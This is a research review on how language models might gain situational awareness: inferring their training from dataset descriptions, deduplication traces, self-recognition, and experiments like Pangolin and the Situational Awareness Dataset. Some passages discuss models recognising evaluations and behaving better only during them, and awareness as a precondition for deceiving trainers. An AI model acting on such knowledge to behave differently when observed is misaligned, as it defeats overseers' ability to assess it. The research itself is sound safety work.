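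Berglund and colleagues note that the Pile, a public collection of training text, already includes papers, web pages and code that cover AI development in detail. They expect future models to know roughly as much about the subject as an engineer does. Training rewards this knowledge because a model that knows how RLHF works will better predict the next sentence of a paper on RLHF. It rewards general knowledge of any subject, such as volcanoes, in the same way. It is less clear whether pretraining rewards a model for applying this knowledge to the text it is predicting, or to itself.

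### Using a paper about the data to predict the data

Berglund and colleagues imagine a model trained on "The Pile v5.1", a dataset that includes a paper about the nearly identical version 5.0 and the code that collected and filtered version 5.1. These documents might specify whose writing the collectors left out on request, or which period they covered for each of 200 sources. If the collectors stopped gathering posts from one forum in March 2022, a model that had learned this could rule out references to later events when predicting an undated post from that forum.

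Their most detailed example, for which they cite Jacob Pfau, concerns repeated passages. Developers remove these because models otherwise tend to memorise them. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee et al., 2021) introduced a method that looks for runs of at least 50 tokens shared by two documents and deletes each one from one of the documents. If the method catches every case, no run of 50 tokens occurs twice in the corpus. So when a document has matched an earlier one for 49 tokens, its next token must differ from the earlier document's.

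A shorter limit makes the reasoning easier to follow. Suppose that the limit is six tokens and every word is one token.

1. The model trains on a document containing "the museum closes early on Mondays". The update makes it more likely to complete the phrase in the same way.
2. Much later, another document begins "the museum closes early on". From memory, the model gives "Mondays" a probability of 0.90, "Sundays" 0.04, and all other words together 0.06.
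3. The corpus also contains descriptions of the deduplication. Suppose the model recalls one and treats it as an instruction. "Mondays" would complete a second copy of a six-word string, and the developers have removed second copies.
4. The model therefore moves the 0.90 to the other words in proportion, which raises "Sundays" to 0.04/0.10 = 0.40.
5. The next word is "Sundays". The loss is $-\ln 0.40 \approx 0.92$, where memory alone would have given $-\ln 0.04 \approx 3.22$. The update strengthens whatever computation produced the better prediction.

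If memory gives the earlier token a probability of $p$, ruling it out lowers the loss by $-\ln(1-p)$. That is 0.69 when $p$ is 0.5 and 2.30 when $p$ is 0.9, so the rule helps most where the memory is strongest. At first the model might apply the rule only when the text discusses deduplication. After enough successes, it might check for long matches everywhere. This habit is odd, because having seen a sentence before is normally a reason to expect it again. It could also conflict with the truth. If the museum does close early on Mondays, the model has to assign a low probability to a fact it has learned.

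The scenario makes several assumptions:

- The developers removed repeats of a fixed length, shorter than the model's context window, across the whole corpus.
- Many pairs of passages match right up to the limit and then differ.
- The model goes through the corpus only once.
- One encounter is enough for it to recognise a match later, tell how long the match is, and recall the token that came next.
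- Several documents describe the procedure, and the model can follow such a description when it isn't in the context.

Real pipelines satisfy the first of these only loosely. *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes a large public dataset, uses the 50-token limit but looks for repeats only within each shard of the data. *Olmo 3* describes a search for repeated passages in 56 separate shards. If documents are assigned to shards at random, two that share a passage have a 1 in 56 chance of landing in the same shard. Otherwise this stage leaves the repeat in place, and a model that had ruled out the remembered token would incur a huge loss. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that removes whole documents when they are nearly identical to others, so two otherwise different documents can still share a long quotation.

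Another problem is that the scenario relies on memory, which deduplication weakens. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) compared models trained with and without deduplication. Among strings that occurred fewer than 35 times in the original data, deduplication reduced the share memorised from 3.6 to 1.2 percent. It made no difference for strings that occurred more than about 100 times, probably because no practical method catches every repeat. So where the memory stays strong, the rule has probably failed. The reward would be small in any case. If one token in a million followed a match of the right length, saving 2.3 on each would lower the average loss by about two millionths.

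The incentive could disappear if developers sampled the training documents independently, for example by drawing each one at random from a fixed collection and putting it back afterwards. An ideal predictor that knew the probabilities of all the documents would then gain nothing from remembering which ones it had already seen. A five-word match might mean only that the first museum document had come up again, in which case "Mondays" would be correct. In a single pass through a deduplicated corpus, by contrast, a document that has already appeared can't appear again. A second pass through the same corpus undermines the rule in a similar way to independent sampling, because every string returns.

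Even where the rule holds, a network might not need the testimony. Berglund and colleagues point out that it could learn from many examples to rely less on memorized text after a long match, and that this kind of learning may always come first. They also describe a case where learning from examples wouldn't work. Suppose many texts in the corpus are followed by a hash, a scrambled code that a fixed program computes from the text. Past hashes don't help predict the next one, so the model would have to use the program, which appears elsewhere in the corpus. But this would require knowledge only of the program, not of the model's own situation.

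Deduplication may not require self-knowledge either. Berglund and colleagues motivate their examples by imagining a human researcher who predicts the same dataset better after reading the papers about it. It helps the researcher to know that the present text belongs to the collection the papers describe, even though the researcher isn't a language model and has no reason to think they are one. Prediction could therefore reward a model for connecting written accounts of curators with its own input, but the model could make that connection without concluding that it is the system in training.

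### Traces without a guide

Some traces might suggest a training process even if no document described the dataset. Most of what a language model reads comes from online sources in the United States in the 2020s. It can learn from them that people have spoken and written in many other places and for thousands of years, which makes its own sample strangely narrow. Berglund and colleagues suggest that this narrowness would make sense to a model that believed it was a language model from that period. It might also find text by similar models unusually easy to predict. The researchers expect that at some point, adding the fact "I am a language model" could simplify its picture of the world. Scientists similarly prefer a simple theory with some unobservable consequences to a complicated one that covers only what they can observe.

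This is an inference to the best explanation, and making it would do little to reduce the network's loss, because the skew, like the unchanging curator's influence, is much the same throughout training. Berglund and colleagues treat the matter as an open question about how networks generalise.

Training can also leave traces inside the network. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, on six sets of facts about famous people, one set after another. They replaced the names with random strings so that nothing the model had learned in pretraining could reveal the order. When they asked the model about these people, its average activations for the six sets lay almost on a straight line, in the order of training. A probe could tell people in the first set from people in the last with over 90 percent accuracy, including people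 it had not been trained on. After thirty more rounds of training on all six sets mixed together, the probe's accuracy fell to about 63 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

After additional fine-tuning, the model could also identify which stage an unfamiliar alias came from, with about 80 percent accuracy. So a network can carry information about its own training history that no text in its data states, and it can learn to report that information, though here the researchers had to supply labelled examples first. Knowing that it learned one fact more recently than another is also far from knowing that someone arranged its training.

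### Does prediction reward knowing one's own situation?

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Evan Hubinger, Adam Jermyn and colleagues, examines whether people could safely use language models purely as predictors. The paper calls the incentive to become situationally aware "only minimally relevant" to performance in pretraining. Even tasks that seem to require situational awareness may not require it. For example, a prompt might describe a model's situation and ask what a well-informed human would do in its place. The model then has to predict a person who understands the situation, but it need not recognize the situation as its own.

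Hubinger and colleagues don't expect this to last. They think a model predicts somewhat better if it understands how it fits into the world, and that this understanding will eventually be the most efficient improvement left for training to find. They say it could help the model account for how people curated the data, use introspection to predict other AI systems and papers about them, predict what AI companies will do, and predict its own outputs if these appear in training.

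Pfau objected in a comment on the online version. He thought the claim that situational awareness is minimally relevant to pretraining fitted badly with the concern, raised elsewhere in the paper, that a predictor might come to believe its data come from a simulation. He also expected the gain from awareness to grow as developers cleaned their data more strictly, for example by removing duplicates. Hubinger replied that awareness does matter in pretraining, quoting the paper's own list in support, but that it matters less there than in reinforcement learning, where the model acts directly in the world. When a model gains this awareness is important to him because it can't deceive its trainers about its goals until it understands that it has trainers.

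The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how large the incentive is. Pfau is probably right that heavier curation gives a predictor more to learn about curators. *Conditioning Predictive Models* itself argues that a good predictor must represent how facts about the world end up in its data, which it calls the model's "camera". A camera might be everything that appeared on certain websites between 2015 and 2022. But representing a camera does not require self-knowledge, as with deduplication.

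Other items on the list have the same limitation. A network may predict text by a similar network well just by continuing as it would anyway, without any belief that the two are similar. Predicting its own outputs would give it a better reason to identify itself, but an ordinary pretraining corpus contains only text that existed before the model did. That text may include outputs from earlier models, which the model could mistake for its own. These arguments can't establish what networks learn. Measurements at pretraining checkpoints and probes of base models test that more directly.

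### Which comes first, the goal or the situation?

According to another argument, a model would grasp what its training aims at before it grasped that it was in training. Pretraining gives a model concepts such as following instructions and avoiding harm, because people write about them constantly, and fine-tuning prompts then state fairly directly what the model should do. Most text, by contrast, contains no clue about the situation of the model reading it. If situational awareness is useful only because it lets a model play along with its trainers for the sake of a distant goal, then neither the awareness nor the goal brings any reward without the other. Gradient descent follows small immediate improvements, so it would not favor developing either one first.

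Hubinger and colleagues note that once a network has a good model of the world, the aim of predicting the next token is very simple to encode, much simpler than the aim of satisfying human preferences. During pretraining, a network could plausibly aim to predict the next token without representing anything about its trainers.

But the argument assumes that training would produce awareness only if awareness improved performance through deception. A model might instead learn how developers train language models because it has to answer questions about the subject or help write the code. It could then infer, by ordinary generalisation, that it is probably such a model too. None of this requires the model to perform better by taking its own updates into account. Even if a model understood its trainers' aims first, that wouldn't show that it had adopted them.

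### Carlsmith's case for awareness by default

Carlsmith thinks advanced models will very likely absorb a lot of general information about the world. He is less certain that they will absorb self-locating information, because it isn't clear that a concept of itself would help a model much in predicting text.

One of Carlsmith's footnotes illustrates the difficulty. He addresses any model that is "currently trying to predict the next token of this text" and says it is a language model in training at OpenAI, on a particular server. He then admits that he made up the details and that the model might be in training at Google instead. Humans and every model trained on a copy of the page will read the same words, and the description will be wrong for most of them. A model can lower its loss by learning how the sentence continues, whether or not it takes the sentence to be about itself.

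Carlsmith's case for expecting self-location by default rests mainly on the jobs people want AI systems to do. He imagines a robot butler that has to know where its body is so it doesn't knock over the plants, what time it is so it can schedule appointments, and what its abilities are so it can judge which tasks to accept. An assistant working on someone's computer needs much of the same knowledge. It has to know whose email it is answering, and it may have live access to the internet, including news about the company that trained it. If developers keep training on such interactions, the model will learn in a setting full of facts about its own circumstances.

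Carlsmith has doubts about how far this extends. A model that says "I am GPT-4, a language model trained by OpenAI" may just have learned that people want this response. Perhaps GPT-4 performed many sophisticated tasks without being situationally aware, and its successors could do the same. Coding seems to require less self-knowledge than running a household, and some research on AI safety may be similar. He therefore thinks it is worth trying to build models that lack such awareness. But he is wary of dismissing a model's self-description as memorised. If the model uses the description coherently in many different situations, he thinks we should assume by default that it has something like real understanding.

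The argument is stronger for the finished assistant than for the base model. A butler learns about itself from its surroundings and from what it has to do in them, and pretraining on documents provides neither. Pretraining does supply concepts such as "language model", "reward" and "safety test", and later training may give the model reasons to apply them to itself.

### Adding documents about evaluation

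If testimony matters, adding more of it should change behaviour. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Katharina Deckenbach and colleagues (*Models that know how evaluations are designed score safer*, 2026) found that knowledge about evaluations acquired through training may make models safer, even when the models do not verbalise any awareness of being evaluated.

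A higher safety score could have two explanations. The documents might have made the models more careful in general, perhaps because writing about evaluation explains which behaviour is harmful and why. Or they might have helped the models recognise tests and behave better during them, in which case the models would be using knowledge about overseers without mentioning it. One could distinguish these explanations by giving the same models equally tempting tasks with no sign of a test and checking whether the improvement remained.

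*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* also gives a direct example of a model acting on descriptions in its training documents. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to write 164,470 documents about a fictional company, Guild AI, whose X100 models add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then fine-tuned another model, Qwen3.5-27B, to predict these documents. Afterwards, the model added the sign when it thought a prompt was a test, and it reasoned at length about whether it was being tested and whether it needed to add the sign. So a model can adopt behaviour that its training documents attribute to a family of AI systems. However, the experiment was designed to produce this effect, with about 90 million tokens on a single theme. The researchers also later trained the model directly on examples with and without the sign,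 so its final behaviour doesn't show the effect of the documents alone.

### Removing documents about AI

The opposite approach is to keep such text out of pretraining, or at least the parts that describe safety tests and how to pass them. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran a large test of filtering, though mainly to learn whether gloomy writing about AI makes models behave badly. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. For one model, they used a list of blocked terms to remove general discussion of AI and negative portrayals of other intelligent non-human beings. The list flagged 9.3 percent of the pretraining data, which they replaced by sampling again from the rest. They trained two others on the unfiltered data plus about one percent invented documents, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well.

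The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one aligned with its developers' intentions and one misaligned. The invented documents covered situations similar to those in the questions drawn from articles, but not those drawn from textbooks. The base models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

| Training text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
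|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI-related text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Filtering thus made a clear difference, and after post-training it lowered scores on seven tests of ability by only about one percentage point on average. But adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The advantage also remained after fine-tuning and DPO. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on text about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the unfiltered model.

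These results show that what people write about AI affects what models do when someone calls them an AI. They are less informative about whether a model infers that it has overseers. Tice and colleagues describe their questions as measuring how a model predicts that an "AI assistant" will behave, which it could do without believing that it is one. They did not test whether the filtered model was worse at recognising tests or knew less about training, and they designed their filter to leave basic knowledge of AI in place. Their models were also far smaller than the leading ones, and they had the resources for only one training run per condition. They see a possible use for filtering here, because detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help it infer when someone is watching.

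Removing a subject completely from training data is difficult. *DETER* (2026), a study that used medical text as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, found that a classifier set to the usual balance between misses and false alarms would leave 15 percent of medical documents in the corpus. It cites earlier evidence that a model's predictions on the filtered subject improve quickly when even a few documents remain. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which also used medicine as its test case, suggests that models can learn effectively from short passages within documents on other topics. Developers would have to discard a lot of harmless text to remove all of these passages by deleting whole documents. Facts about AI training may be even harder to isolate because they appear in business news, software manuals and fiction.

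Developers may also want models to have this knowledge. Berglund and colleagues note that some AI safety plans involve language models doing the research, which might require training them on as much information about AI development as possible.

A sufficiently capable model might even infer what the filter had removed. Carlsmith expects this to become harder to prevent as models grow more sophisticated, because the remaining text contains clues. For example, if every article about AI were removed from the business news of the 2020s, the rest would still report soaring profits at chip makers and a rush to build power stations for data centres. A model that understood economics might notice that something was missing, but it would still have to work out who had removed it and why.

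## From facts about AI systems to knowledge about oneself

A model may know that companies train chatbots on human ratings and score them on hidden tests. To conclude that a company is doing this to it, the model also needs to know that it is one of those chatbots. Documents about AI can't establish this by themselves. Something in the model's own input or behaviour has to match the documents' description of a chatbot.

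A model that says "I am a language model" may still lack the premise, because RLHF rewards models for accurate statements about themselves, as Berglund and colleagues note. A model may also fail to connect its own name with itself. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) showed ten models a series of texts and asked which of the ten had written each one. In its reasoning, GPT-5 ruled out its own name because "OpenAI's gpt-5 isn't released yet".

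Better evidence would come from a task that a model can do only by applying a learned fact to itself, without a reminder of the fact in the prompt. Researchers have mostly tested parts of this ability separately, often using invented AI systems so that pretraining can't have supplied the answers.

### Acting on a description

Berglund and colleagues invented seven chatbots with different habits. Pangolin answers in German, for example, and Aardvark gives a country's international calling code. They fine-tuned base models on descriptions of the chatbots, but not on examples of these habits. They then prompted each model with a chatbot's name and a question, without letting it write out any reasoning. A model given Pangolin's name and an English question about the weather passed if it replied in German.

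After fine-tuning on one description of each chatbot, repeated 300 times, GPT-3 scored at most 6 percent, compared with 2 percent before fine-tuning, and the researchers attribute the difference to noise. With 300 paraphrases of each description instead, it scored 17 percent. Larger models did better. Even the smallest learned to repeat the descriptions almost perfectly, but it still failed to respond the way Pangolin is described as responding.

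A harder version of the test named only the company behind the chatbot, so the model had to combine "Latent released Pangolin" with the fact, from a separate document, that Pangolin answers in German. The best average score over the seven tasks was 9 percent, although with one prompt GPT-3 models answered in German most of the time.

Text about real AI systems is often mistaken or out of date, so a model also has to judge which sources to trust. Berglund and colleagues wrote conflicting descriptions of 60 chatbots and attributed them to two made-up news outlets. Further documents supported one outlet or the other on 40 of the chatbots. When they supported the same outlet on three-quarters of those 40, GPT-3 gave that outlet's version for 92 percent of the remaining chatbots.

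Descriptions can also change which behaviors reinforcement learning finds. In another experiment, LLaMA-7B wrote film reviews as Pangolin. It earned up to 1 point for positive sentiment and 10 points for writing in German, which the English prompt didn't mention. One version was trained on documents about all the chatbots, and a control version was trained on the same documents except those about Pangolin. The control never found the German bonus and levelled off at a reward of 0.94. The other version wrote in German 88 percent of the time after 500 updates and earned 9.16. The documents about Pangolin had led it to produce some German, which reinforcement learning could then strengthen. After this training, the model tended to use German even when the prompt named a different chatbot, so the behavior no longer depended on the description of Pangolin.

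In all these tests, the prompt tells the model which chatbot to be. The tests therefore measure whether the model can use its general knowledge about a chatbot, but they don't measure self-location, the ability to work out which chatbot it is, because a model can play Pangolin without believing that it is Pangolin.

### Values that no document states

Much of the useful information about a model's overseers, such as which answers a particular group of raters prefers, does not appear in any document. The evidence would be spread over many training examples. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can combine such evidence and put the result into words.

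Researchers gave five large cities code names such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to state the distance from each one to known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. Each distance fits a circle of places, so no single example identified the city. When asked which city a code stood for, the model was right 56 percent of the time. It could also pick out a food eaten there. To test whether it was just naming famous cities, the researchers checked how often it gave the same answer for the wrong code.

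The model seems to have worked out the cities during training rather than when asked. An ordinary GPT-3.5 given up to 200 of the examples in its prompt, again without written reasoning, essentially failed. In a similar task with biased coins, telling a 70 percent chance of heads from an 80 percent chance required pooling at least 122 flips. The probabilities that the fine-tuned models gave identified the coin they had learned from in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and all eight for GPT-4.

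A code name makes the task easier, because the model can attach what it learns to "City 50337". An overseer whom no text mentions has no such label. The closest test of that case used training examples that each came from one of two hidden arithmetic functions, without naming the functions or indicating how many there were. GPT-3.5 learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly, but it did poorly, though better than chance, at picking the two functions from a list. Treutlein and colleagues thought it unlikely that the models of 2024 would make such inferences in situations that matter for safety. However, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task that both attempted.

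### Describing one's own habits

A hidden value can also be a fact about the model. Jan Betley and colleagues (*Tell me about yourself*, 2025) fine-tuned models to prefer risky lotteries. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. Models that had learned to write code with security flaws described their code as insecure.

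Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated three of these experiments on open models in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. The third was a game in which the model tries to make another player say a secret word without saying it first. They trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on the behaviour alone and then asked the model about itself. They also tried replacing the adapter with a single steering vector. The table gives the share of answers they classed as self-aware.

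| Trained behaviour | Adapter on all layers | Smallest adapter, on one layer | One steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing risky lotteries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | 82% | 85% | 87% |
| Making a player say "ring" | 72% | 66% | 66% |
| Making a player say "spring" | 68% | 56% | 61% |

A vector from the wrong task gave only 10 to 22 percent, so the effect was specific to each behaviour.

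It's debatable whether these models know anything about themselves. A vector that pushes a model towards risk in general would make it both choose the gamble and answer "risk" when asked whether it prefers risk or safety, and the model wouldn't need to examine its own choices. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* nevertheless takes a similar result with a steering vector as a sign that the self-description is partly introspective. Bozoukov and colleagues suspect that the model may instead be adopting a persona suited to the task, in which case the behaviour and the description would both belong to that persona. This is plausible because, as *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes, a model that learned to give nineteenth-century names for birds began to act in general as if it came from the nineteenth century.

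The ability is also unreliable in models without special training for it, according to *Introspection Adapters* (2026), and *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) cites evidence that it weakens when the behaviour appears only after a trigger. A model might therefore be especially poor at reporting a habit it shows only under test conditions.

A general persona is a less likely explanation when the habit is arbitrary. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained models to make choices for 100 fictitious characters, such as Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine. Each character had random weights for five attributes, such as noise and price, and the training data contained only the choices. At an early checkpoint, the choices of a model with 32 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences,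 but the preferences it stated when asked had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. By a later checkpoint, the correlation between stated preferences and choices had risen to 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report its preferences. Smaller models of the same family learned to choose almost as well but never became accurate reporters under the same training.

Atkinson and colleagues think the difference comes from where the information is stored. The accurate reporter stored the preferences five or six layers earlier, where its existing machinery for putting things into words could perhaps reach them. A smaller model reported much more accurately when they trained only its early layers. So a network can have a habit long before it can describe it. But these preferences belonged to Gregor Samsa and the other characters, and the model didn't have to regard them as its own.

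Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that an accurate report may come from stored knowledge about oneself rather than from observing one's own processing. Stored knowledge might be enough to infer a trainer, just as people can infer from a scar that they once had an operation. Another of their results is more troubling for that inference. Earlier work had found that models could sometimes tell when researchers had altered their activations. Singh and colleagues added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept, and four open models often reported tampering in those trials too. A report of tampering may therefore mean only that something seemed unusual.

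The questions in these studies can also give away part of the answer. In one prompt, Bozoukov and colleagues tell the model that they have fine-tuned it to choose between lotteries in a particular way, and ask which way. The model has to identify the habit, but it doesn't have to infer that somebody trained it.

### From behaviour to a name

Berglund and colleagues gave a model a chatbot's name and tested whether it could produce that chatbot's behaviour. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) reversed the task by showing models behaviour and having them infer whose it was, using descriptions learned in training. This is inference to the best explanation, with the candidate explanations stored in the model's weights. A model inferring what it is would be in much the same position.

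The researchers used three personas. Pangolin answers in German whatever language the question is in, Albatross gives only a "yes" or "no" and always the wrong one, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. For each persona, the researchers wrote five question-and-answer pairs by hand, and a language model expanded them into 300. They checked that the pairs contained no examples of the behaviour, then fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on them to make the treatment models. The control models had no such training.

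The order of the information in those pairs matters. Berglund and colleagues had found that a model fine-tuned on "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014" was no more likely to name Smith when a prompt asked for the mayor. Some of Imran and colleagues' pairs put the behaviour first, for instance by asking where users can get replies in German and answering "Pangolin". These pairs therefore trained the model to produce a name from a description, but no training example contained both a name and an actual German reply.

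Each test began with a conversation in which the assistant had already answered some questions in one persona's style. The next message asked the model what its name was and how it behaved. The researchers ran 100 conversations for each number of example answers.

With no examples at all, the treatment version of GPT-4o called itself Pangolin 49 percent of the time. After one or more German replies it did so at least 84 percent of the time, and the next most common persona, Axolotl, came up less than 1 percent of the time. The controls never identified themselves as any of the three. That is no surprise, since they had never read the names, so the comparison with the 49 percent is more informative. If these frequencies measured belief, the odds on Pangolin would have risen from

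$$\frac{0.49}{0.51} \approx 0.96 \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{0.84}{0.16} = 5.25$$

which is the effect of evidence about 5.5 times as likely under Pangolin as otherwise. German replies to English questions should count for far more than that, because ordinary assistants hardly ever give them. The high starting point is interesting too. Merely reading about Pangolin, in documents that describe it from outside, had made the model claim the name about half the time.

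The models largely failed the other tests. GPT-4o didn't reliably name Albatross from that persona's wrong answers, and it called itself Axolotl less often after seeing Axolotl's replies than before. GPT-4o mini showed no convincing sign of the ability for any persona. The models did better at describing the behaviour, but they could do that by reading the conversation.

Imran and colleagues suggest that "Pangolin" may have been easier to produce because it takes fewer tokens than the other names, but they admit that this wouldn't explain why the model also described Pangolin's behaviour more often. The evidence for Pangolin may also have been easier to recognise. A German answer stands out from its first words, while a run of vowels becomes noticeable only gradually, and a wrong "yes" could come from any badly informed assistant.

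Even the success with Pangolin has two possible explanations. The model might have recognised the behaviour as "replies in German" and then recalled which chatbot does that. Or training might have linked the name to German so strongly that the replies were enough to trigger it. Imran and colleagues propose, but didn't test, questions that could separate the two, such as which chatbot would *not* have written the replies, or whether the model's namesake is an amphibian. An association alone wouldn't be enough to answer either question.

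Neither explanation requires self-location in the full sense. The conversation included the assistant's earlier replies, so the researchers say that asking the model for its name was equivalent to asking which chatbot had written them. An outsider reading the transcript could have reached the same answer.

### Training towards a described persona

In a second experiment, Imran and colleagues moved the examples from the conversation into training. This is closer to reinforcement learning, which gradually shifts a model's behaviour towards something that its training text may have described.

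Only Axolotl was suitable, because the share of words that begin with a vowel can rise in steps. The researchers instructed another model to favour such words when answering questions, then sorted its answers by the share it achieved. They fine-tuned the treatment and control models in seven rounds of 50 answers each. Between 30 and 40 percent of words began with a vowel in the first round's answers, and more than 90 percent did in the last round's. None of this material named Axolotl or described its habit.

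For three rounds the two versions of GPT-4o behaved similarly. In the fourth, the treatment model's share of vowel-initial words jumped to 50 percent, which the control reached only after the seventh. GPT-4o mini showed no significant difference. Reading about a behaviour seems to have helped the larger model learn it.

It's less clear that the model learned faster *because* it had worked out which persona the training was aiming at. When the researchers asked for its name between rounds, it called itself Axolotl increasingly often until the second round, then less often, apart from a spike at the fifth. From the sixth round, it used the name less often than it had at the start. The model was therefore identifying itself as Axolotl less often just as the advantage in behaviour appeared. Imran and colleagues suggest that it may have been forgetting its earlier training, as networks often do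 when they learn something new. But the descriptions might also have made the behaviour easier to learn without the model concluding anything about its identity.

The control doesn't rule out a more mundane explanation. The treatment model had an extra round of fine-tuning on short answers of similar length, which made its later answers shorter too, and Imran and colleagues don't know how that affected the results. A stricter control would have been trained on the same number of documents, all about the other chatbots, similar to the control in Berglund and colleagues' film-review experiment.

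### The Situational Awareness Dataset

Rudolf Laine and colleagues took a more direct approach in *Me, Myself, and AI* (2024), which introduced the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD). It has over 13,000 questions in seven categories and tests models without special fine-tuning. According to *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025), SAD's tasks include stating facts about oneself, recognising one's own text, identifying the context of deployment, and following instructions that depend on self-knowledge. In a task of the last kind, a model might be told to answer in capitals if it is an AI and in lower case if it is human, and it would fail if it could only recite what it is.

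In 2024, all 16 models that Laine and colleagues tested on the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD) did better than chance, but the best, Claude 3 Opus, was still far below a human baseline on some tasks. Chat models outscored their base models on SAD but had no such advantage in general knowledge. This fits Carlsmith's expectation that a model learns about its situation more from its job as an assistant than from pretraining. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* notes a moderate correlation between SAD scores and a standard test of knowledge, which raises the question of how much SAD measures beyond general ability. The review also cites a 2025 study by Phuong and colleagues that used stronger methods and found that models failed tasks meant to require situational awareness.

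The closest recent results come from *AwarenessBench*, which adapts three of SAD's tasks and tests 18 models. In one task, a model has to say whether replying thoughtfully to messages or relying on its charm and beauty is the more practical way for it to persuade someone. Scores on this task averaged only about 62 percent above chance. Models did much better at judging which stage of development a text belongs to, the only ability in which the median model beat all three groups of human participants. Overall scores ranged from 45.8 to 66.1 out of 100, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at the top, but they can't be compared with SAD totals because they also cover unrelated skills such as understanding cultural norms. The newest models in the study, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, date from 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to what the leading models of late 2026 can do.

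### Recognising one's own text

A model's own words could help it locate itself. If it can distinguish them from text written by others, it can detect that its output comes back as input and resembles what people say AI systems write.

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether models can recognise their own writing. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) lists several studies in which models recognised their own summaries or continuations. In one of them, a chat model succeeded where its base model did poorly. But when Bai and colleagues asked ten models to choose the author of a text from a list of all ten, the models were right about 10 or 11 percent of the time, and guessing would give 10. On the longer texts, 97.7 percent of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although these had written only 40 percent of the texts. Some models' reasoning linked good writing with those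 families. When asked only "did you write this?", the models averaged 82 percent accuracy on short texts and 72 percent on long ones, but always answering no would have scored 90.

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) offers a way to reconcile these findings. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct claimed its own one-sentence summaries with a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 and almost never claimed human ones. But it claimed its base model's summaries with about the same probability as its own, and text it had written as a pirate with a probability of only 0.05. The model seems to recognise the assistant style it learned in post-training rather than the output of its own network. Such a model could distinguish its own writing from a human journalist's and still do badly at identifying it among the writing of ten rival assistants.

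Models also show signs of recognizing their own text when nobody asks them about it. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how uncertain chat models were about the next token while reading different texts. Each of five models was less uncertain when reading its own answers than when reading another model's answers to the same questions. The effect was absent in the smallest models and largest in those with about 70 billion weights. In the 32-billion-weight version of Olmo 3, the effect was essentially missing from the base model and appeared with supervised fine-tuning, at first only for text in the assistant's turn. DPO extended it to text outside that turn, and reinforcement learning strengthened it.

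"Recognition" may be too strong a word for this. Even a base model becomes more certain after a series of tokens to which it assigned high probability, and a model usually assigns high probability to its own text. The network could therefore track whether it wrote a text without representing itself as an author.

In a further experiment by G. and Lindsey, a model comes closer to detecting an outside agent. They asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to think of a food and describe it, but inserted the opening words "Haggis is" into its answer. They then had it report whether someone had written the beginning for it. In the five subject areas where such insertions reliably triggered detection, it gave "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. When the researchers replaced its stored representation of the request with one from a request specifically about haggis, the probability fell below 0.01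 in four of the five areas. The model had apparently compared what it was going to say with the words in the answer. Unlike a weight update, this interference happens within the conversation and leaves the model something to compare, although the researchers had to raise the possibility that someone had interfered.

### From invented chatbots to real developers

A model trying to infer its real developers would in several ways have a harder task than GPT-4o had with Pangolin. GPT-4o had just learned about three chatbots with bizarre, distinct habits. Texts describing real AI systems are scattered through trillions of tokens, and the systems often behave alike. A polite refusal or a bulleted list could come from any of dozens of assistants, so it would be weak evidence for any particular developer.

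The documents about Pangolin were also accurate, whereas real training texts mostly predate the model that learns from them and so describe its predecessors. GPT-5's remark about its own release shows the kind of mistake a model can make when it treats an old record as current. To avoid it, a model would have to reason that it is probably newer than any model it has read about. The bias that Bai and colleagues found suggests that a little-known company's model could also wrongly conclude that it comes from a famous company. It would still be right that somebody trained it, and knowledge of how such companies usually work might be enough for it to anticipate a test.

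Other differences make the real case easier. Neither Berglund and colleagues nor Treutlein and colleagues allowed written reasoning, whereas current models can recall one fact, write it down and use it to find the next. Developers often state a model's name and maker in its instructions, so the model doesn't have to infer them from style. Larger models also did better in nearly all of these experiments, so the failures of GPT-3 and GPT-4o mini are weak evidence about systems several generations later.

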